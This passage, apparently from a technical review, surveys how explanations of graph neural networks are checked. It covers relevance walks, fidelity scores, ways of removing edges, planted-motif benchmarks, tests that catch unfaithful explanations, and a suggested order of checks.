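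In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) studied coarser force fields, which replace a whole molecule or amino acid with a single bead. They added up the contributions of all the walks that visit the same two beads, or the same three. The three-bead contributions were close to zero in methane but substantial in water, where they favoured angles of 50 to 60 degrees, consistent with how water molecules pack. Two network designs gave similar results. A separate model that used only pairs of beads reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles in water, which supports the finding.

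Bonneau and colleagues also applied the method to NTL9, a protein fragment with 39 amino acids. In the 2024 preprint of the study, they replaced two amino acids that laboratory experiments had shown to be important for the folded shape. Replacing a water-repelling amino acid with a polar one made its contacts with neighbouring strands less stable. Replacing the other with a bulkier one destabilised a whole helix and even affected contacts that didn't involve the replaced amino acid. Both results are plausible, but two well-known mutations are a weak test.

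Klaus-Robert Müller co-invented GNN-LRP and co-wrote both studies of fast algorithms and both studies of force fields. Evidence from researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger.

### Can a person read a list of walks?

A full list of walks is usually too long to read, and even in a short one, many entries differ in ways that mean little to the reader. The walks aab, aba and abb, for example, involve the same two nodes and differ only in the layers at which the signal moved, which matters to someone studying the network but is of no use to a chemist. Bonneau and colleagues called such a sequence "rather abstract" and wrote that it doesn't correspond to any meaningful physical quantity, so they combined walks into contributions from pairs and triplets.

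Walks are easiest to interpret when the order of the steps has a meaning outside the network. In a chain of infection, for example, each step is a contact between two people. Short phrases also work well, since a reader can judge whether "dead weight" or "no more" should count as negative. For molecules, Schnake and colleagues found that they could not always fit all the detail into one picture of the dipole moment, and drew separate pictures for walks crossing zero, one, two and three edges.

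Showing only the top walks shortens the list but can make it misleading. In the path example, all five walks have relevance 1, so any top three would be arbitrary. Xiong and colleagues' search keeps only walks with positive relevance. For a molecule that causes mutations, the top ten walks included the amino group and the carbon ring responsible, but not the carbon atoms that counted against the prediction. A list is more informative if it also shows how much of the total positive and negative relevance it covers.

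None of these studies tested whether people given a list of walks could predict the model's behaviour better than people given a heatmap of nodes. Walks also don't explain what the hidden units represent. They show, for example, that information passed from the nitrogen atom to the ring, but identifying that information requires interpreting the units or directions that carried it.

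## Checking a graph explanation

Heatmaps, edge masks and walks can give different explanations of the same prediction, and there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. *Zorro* (2021) describes three common ways around this problem, all of which depend on assumptions that often fail. Researchers score explanations on real graphs without knowing the correct one, remove the highlighted parts and retrain the model, or use artificial graphs for which they know the correct explanation.

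### The two fidelity scores

The most common scores need no known answer. Suppose that a model gives its predicted class a probability P(G) for the graph G, and that the explanation is a subgraph S. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, describe two scores, which researchers average over many graphs:

Fid₊ = P(G) − P(G without S)
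Fid₋ = P(G) − P(S alone)

If S contains what the model needs, removing S should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only S should change it little. A good explanation therefore has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two scores in the harmonic mean of Fid₊ and 1 − Fid₋, which is high only if Fid₊ is high and Fid₋ is low.

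For example, suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of causing mutations, and gives an empty graph a probability of 0.20.

| Explanation | P without it | P with only it | Fid₊ | Fid₋ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NO₂ group | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Two bonds elsewhere | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| The whole molecule | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

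The NO₂ group scores far better than the two other bonds, but the whole molecule scores best. As *BAGEL* (2022) points out, the full input is also a faithful explanation, so these scores mean little unless one also compares the sizes of the explanations. The definitions are also worth checking, because *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses the name Fid₋ for the accuracy that remains, so a higher value is better in its results.

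Fid₊ also fails to penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose that an explanation contains one edge that matters and nine that don't. Removing all ten lowers the output as much as removing only the one that matters. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that several removal scores have this problem, and proposed deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. Deleting one edge at random has a 1 in 10 chance of removing the important edge from the ten-edge explanation, but always removes it from an explanation that contains only that edge. They tested their score on GSAT, which selects a subgraph as part of its prediction. When the explanation grew from 30% of the edges to 90%, their score fell from 54 to 34, while an existing score rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

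They also proved that a perfect faithfulness score can be useless. If an ordinary graph network is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same result, a perfectly faithful explanation has to include everything that can reach the output, so no shorter explanation can be perfectly faithful.

### What it means to remove an edge

Suppose a node averages the values of three neighbours, 3, 3 and 6, to get 4. Deleting the edge from the third neighbour leaves two values with an average of 3. Keeping the edge but setting its message to zero gives (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. If the node adds the values instead, both operations give 6.

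Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) proved in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the two ways of removing an edge always agree in GINs with sum aggregation. They can disagree in GCNs, which rescale messages by the number of neighbours, and in attention networks, which recompute the weights when an edge is removed. Computing an explainer's scores also requires choosing one of these methods, so Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients for edges and tested each with both kinds of removal. They used nine datasets, networks with two to five layers, and ten training seeds for each setting.

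In 10 of the 11 analysable combinations of dataset and network, the kind of removal affected how the two rankings compared. In nine, each ranking did better under the removal used to build it. Researchers could therefore make their own explainer look better by testing it with the matching operation. Neither operation is wrong, since deletion suits questions about a molecule without a certain bond, and silencing suits questions about the information that travels along the bond.

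Software usually stores an undirected edge as two arrows, one in each direction, so removing only one still lets messages pass the other way. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both arrows together, the kind of removal mattered in all 11 cases.

### Graphs the model has never seen

The output may also fall because the remaining graph is unlike those the model was trained on. Zheng and colleagues note that an NO₂ group in a MUTAG molecule has only two edges, so keeping only that group leaves a fragment much smaller than the training molecules. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that removing atoms or bonds can also break the valency rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form. The problem is worse for graphs than for sets, where a smaller bag of tissue patches is still a fairly normal input.

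In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed how much this can distort the scores. When they removed the irrelevant edges first from artificial graphs that contained either a house or a grid, accuracy fell, although it should have stayed the same. On molecules, the model's internal vectors for fragments that cause toxicity were more like those of harmless molecules. The keep-only score was best for random edges on one dataset and for a ranking that reversed the true explanation on another.

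*NICE* (2026) reports that the model's representation of a graph shifts clearly even when the true explanation determines what to keep, so a better explainer would not fully solve the problem. The paper attributes the shift to masks that multiply messages by numbers below 1, which weakens all the signals as they pass through the network. It proposes corrupting the messages with noise instead.

Researchers have proposed several other ways to keep the test graphs realistic. For their robust versions of the fidelity scores, Zheng and colleagues delete random subsets of edges instead of a whole subgraph, so each test graph stays closer to the original. Azzolin and colleagues also tried replacing the part outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. According to *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), methods such as ProxyExplainer construct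 a substitute graph that resembles the training data. How realistic these substitutes are depends on the method that produces them.

Amara and colleagues instead removed the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, continued training the model on the reduced graphs, measured its accuracy, and repeated this for larger shares. With this extra training, removing irrelevant edges no longer lowered accuracy. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) likewise found that lightly retraining the classifier eased the problem. But as with ROAR on images, the test then measures how much information the remaining edges contain, not what the original model used.

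For node features, one can shuffle a feature's values among the nodes instead of setting them to zero. Each value then still comes from the data, and the loss of accuracy measures how much the model depended on the feature. As *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains, shuffling breaks the feature's link with the labels, the graph and the other features. Breaking the link with the other features can produce impossible nodes, such as a carbon atom with the charge of an oxygen atom, so shuffling reduces the problem of unrealistic inputs but doesn't remove it.

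### Planting the answer

Researchers can use artificial datasets to check an explanation without removing parts of the graph. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a graph's label depends on whether a house motif or a five-node cycle is attached to it, so they can check whether the explanation highlights the attached motif.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected to this comparison in 2021 because the model may have used something else to find the label. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and a five-node cycle contains no triangle, so a model could distinguish the two by looking only for triangles. A faithful explanation would then highlight only the triangle's three edges, half of the six that the comparison treats as correct. If the graphs are otherwise the same size, the model could also count edges, since a house has one more edge than the cycle.

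*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found this problem in a benchmark where the house was the official answer. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. The paper therefore recommends searching for the smallest motif that is enough for the specific trained model. This makes the answer more relevant to that model, but the search has to test isolated motifs, which may again be unlike anything in the model's training data.

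Sahoo and Mishra planted a node feature instead of a motif, turning it on for 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others. They then trained new networks and averaged integrated gradients over ten varied nodes from the class. The planted feature ranked first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network and in the top three in the other two. The models very probably used such a strong clue, so this is a useful test of whether an explainer can find an obvious shortcut. A weaker clue would be harder to find, and an explanation that left it out would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have used it.

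Scoring explanations against planted answers sometimes gives similar results to removal tests. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports strong positive correlations between the two on three datasets. But Amara and colleagues found that the two generally did not match on their datasets. For all but one of them, the true explanation had a keep-only score of only about 0.5 out of 1. Agreement on a few benchmarks therefore doesn't justify relying on a removal score elsewhere.

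### Testing the tests on bad explanations

Another check is whether the scores reject explanations known to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) did this in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, using models in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier receives only that subgraph. Such models seem faithful by design.

In one dataset, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The classifier then predicts every label correctly from the selected node, but the explanation includes no red or blue nodes.

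Azzolin and colleagues trained models to behave this way and measured how often different tests rejected the explanations. The ranges cover three model designs.

| Test | Coloured nodes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 4–5% |
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 21–70% |
| Swap in the rest of another graph | 0–3% | 99% |
| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49% | 94–97% |

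Azzolin and colleagues designed the last test themselves. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if the prediction ever changes. With up to 50 attempts per graph, it was the most reliable test overall. But it can also reject a faithful explanation, because a single partial graph unlike the training data may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider trusting an unfaithful explanation worse than rejecting a faithful one.

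Similar explanations appeared without deliberate training. On handwritten digits, the model SMGNN was 87% accurate but highlighted the background, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. The test rejected only 2.4% of the explanations from GSAT, which highlighted the digits. On a dataset of sentences, the test rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT had selected the whole graph each time.

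### What the comparisons found

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, 2020) is an early work on checking graph explanations, and Amara and colleagues cite it for the criteria of accuracy, faithfulness and stability. *Probing GNN Explainers* then compared nine methods, including random ones, on nine real datasets. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs with planted motifs.

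Amara and colleagues' retraining test gave different results for gradient methods than earlier comparisons, including Agarwal and colleagues'. They tested 12 explainers on six datasets. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and PGExplainer found fewer informative edges than random selection, while GNNExplainer did much better. However, random selection did about as well as the true explanation on all but one of the datasets with a known answer. Many edges carry overlapping information, and removing a few edges of a motif at random may be enough to destroy it. Failing to beat random selection in this test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it sounds.

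Guo and colleagues' comparison, from May 2026, varied the model instead of the explainer. They trained eight kinds of graph model on eight node classification datasets and scored edges by their gradients. For each node, they masked the top 10% of edges within two steps and compared the combined fidelity score with the score from masking random edges. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average lead over random edges was 31 points for GFT, 27 for GraphSAGE and 24 for GIT. The other five models averaged 14 points or less. Some leads were tiny, such as 1.2 points for GraphMAE on one dataset.

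Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models consistently give edge scores that beat random ones. Their numbers support a milder conclusion, that gradients usually beat random edges but often not by much. Part of this advantage may come from distance, since edges that touch the node probably have larger gradients than edges two steps away. Random edges at the same distances would be a harder baseline to beat.

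Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested explanations by using them to train new models. They reasoned that an explanation that identifies the real cause of a label should help a model on unfamiliar graphs. They divided each of four datasets into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the others. For each of eight explainers, they found the connected pattern it highlighted most often, then trained a new model with a penalty for responding to nodes outside that pattern. The score is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a model trained normally, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 scores 5.

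This took 11,200 models. With the true explanations, a graph attention network improved in every case in the main results, by between 0.01% and 10.6%. The explainers' patterns helped less. On molecules, most improved the model, but gradient times input made it worse in two of four cases. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which matched every node and left nothing to penalise. The scores are somewhat inflated, since Zhang and colleagues reported the best result among the unfamiliar quarters.

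More importantly, the test measures whether an explanation is right about the world. If the original model relied on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would show the shortcut, and a new model trained on that explanation would probably score badly. The test is therefore useful to a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity, but not to someone checking a model for shortcuts.

### Explanations that change too easily

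*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* tested several explainers on graphs with a few altered edges. The model's predictions stayed correct, but the explanations changed drastically. The alterations were chosen to cause this, using limited knowledge of the explainer, so the results don't show how often explanations change this much by accident. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) also found that changes to a graph can produce very different explanations while preserving the prediction.

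The model may use different evidence in the altered graph, so a different explanation is not necessarily wrong. If the old explanation still has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋ when scored on the altered graph, that graph has at least two good explanations and the explainer returned only one.

Explanations can also change when the graph and the model stay the same. Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer from different random masks and often got weakly correlated rankings. The rankings had not clearly settled even after 1,600 optimisation steps, compared with 100 in their main experiment.

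### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks that can rule an explanation out, and to leave a person's judgement until last.

1. Compare the explanation with random subgraphs of the same size, preferably connected ones if the explanation is connected. If 30 out of 100 random subgraphs lower the probability just as much when removed, the explanation has shown little. Use the same kind of removal throughout, and report which kind it was.
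2. Replace the model's weights with random numbers and explain the prediction again, as Adebayo and colleagues did for images. If the same edges come out on top, the explanation probably reflects the shape of the graph, such as which nodes have the most neighbours.
3. Compare different explainers at the same sparsity, meaning the same share of edges. Amara and colleagues recommend a share small enough that every method has actually scored the edges it includes. If one method gives a score to only 10% of the edges, a comparison at 30% fills two thirds of its explanation arbitrarily. They used shares between 10% and 30%, depending on the dataset.
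4. Repeat the explanation with several random seeds, first for the explainer and then for training the model. Sahoo and Mishra measure stability as the intersection over union of two lists of top features, so {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} score 0.5. Disagreement between runs of the explainer is a fault in the explanation, but two separately trained models may really work differently.
5. Show the explanations that remain to a domain expert, along with some random ones, without saying which are which. A chemist can recognise a group that is known to cause mutations, or notice that the model relies on something irrelevant. But the expert judges whether the explanation makes sense, not whether the model used it. Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations closely matched the ones people expected, while the predictions also relied on information that the explanations left out.
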